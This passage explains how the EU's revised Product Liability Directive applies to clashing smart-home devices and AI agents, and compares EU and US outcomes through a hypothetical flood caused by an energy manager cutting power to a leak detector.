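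Liability under the Directive is "no-fault", so an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Software is a product whether it runs on a device or on a distant server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as one. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

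A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider the "reasonably foreseeable effect" of other products that people can be expected to use with it, and the introductory text gives a smart home as an example. The effect doesn't have to travel through a network connection, so the wording could cover a robot vacuum that sets off a motion sensor.

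The clause covers only the effects of other products on the product under examination. It applies readily to a leak detector that loses power when an energy manager switches off its socket. A claim against the energy manager would have to rely more on the general test of expected safety, which is still available because courts have to consider all the circumstances.

A manufacturer is liable for a defective service connected to its product if it supplied the service or consented to the connection. Merely making a connection possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as consent. A heat-pump company that supports Matter therefore isn't responsible for every agent that sends its pump a command. It may still be liable if the pump itself responds unsafely to a foreseeable command.

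If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. That company can then seek the others' shares from them. The residents therefore don't have to work out each company's share, but they must first prove that at least one product was defective. If both agents were reasonably safe and the combination still caused harm, the residents may get no compensation under the Directive, although they could try a claim under national contract or negligence law.

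Claimants can now prove their case more easily. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product lacks logging that other laws require. It can make a similar presumption if a defect is likely but the case is too complex for the claimant to prove, and the claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

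A vendor could argue that nobody could have discovered the clash, given the state of scientific knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what that vendor knew. Researchers have published examples of clashes in homes since 2003, so this defence looks weak for any clash of a familiar type. Countries can also restrict the defence.

The Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. Residents therefore can't use it to recover the cost of running a heater and an air conditioner against each other all night. Fortune's *smart home* page lists a September 2026 report of Samsung customers complaining of spoiled food after an update disabled their fridges. Food is separate property from the fridge, so similar damage could qualify if the fridge was sold after 9 December.

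The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules, while a leading centre-right member argues that the existing AI Act is enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses another part of the debate, the difficulty of dividing responsibility among several companies.

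### One flooded kitchen under two legal systems

Suppose a house has a leak detector that plugs into a smart socket and closes the water valve when it senses a flood. At six in the evening, electricity becomes expensive, and an energy manager from another vendor switches the socket off. At seven, a hose that a plumber fitted badly comes off the washing machine. The valve stays open, and the water causes 12,000 euros of damage to the floor and furniture.

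If the owners bought both products under the new EU rules, they have a good argument against the detector's maker. The detector is meant to prevent this kind of damage, and its maker could easily have foreseen that a smart socket might lose power. A battery, or a valve that closes when the power fails, would have prevented most of the flood. The owners could also argue, against the energy manager's vendor, that the public expects such software to leave a socket alone until somebody has confirmed what is plugged into it.

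If the court finds both products defective, the owners can collect the whole 12,000 euros from either company. The plumber's mistake doesn't reduce that amount, though the owners' carelessness might, for instance if they had ignored a clear instruction never to use a switched socket. But a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and neither company can use its terms of service to exclude its liability under the Directive.

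In the United States, the result would depend on the state, because product liability is mainly state law. The owners would usually have to show a defect in the detector's manufacture, design or warnings. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, and the missing battery would again strongly support the owners' case.

A product-liability claim over the energy manager is harder to bring in the United States, because courts haven't settled whether standalone software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but other courts don't have to agree. If the software isn't a product, the owners would have to show negligence or breach of contract. American procedure generally allows them to demand the vendor's logs before trial, but they might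 first have to overcome terms that require private arbitration or limit damages.

How the bill is divided may differ most. Suppose a jury finds the detector's maker 50% responsible, the energy manager's vendor 30% and the plumber 20%, for damage of $12,000. Some states would let the owners collect everything from one company. In states where each party pays only its own share, the maker would owe $6,000, the vendor $3,600 and the plumber $2,400. If the maker had gone bankrupt, the owners could lose its $6,000 share. In the EU, they could still recover the full amount from the energy manager's vendor if its product was also defective.

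On either side of the Atlantic, the owners would probably claim on their home insurance first. The insurer could then pursue the companies, but would need the same evidence as the owners. Under the Directive, the owners generally have three years to begin a case, but an energy manager that works through Google's Home APIs must delete the data it gets from them after ten days. The owners or their insurer should therefore request the logs immediately and ask the companies to preserve them.
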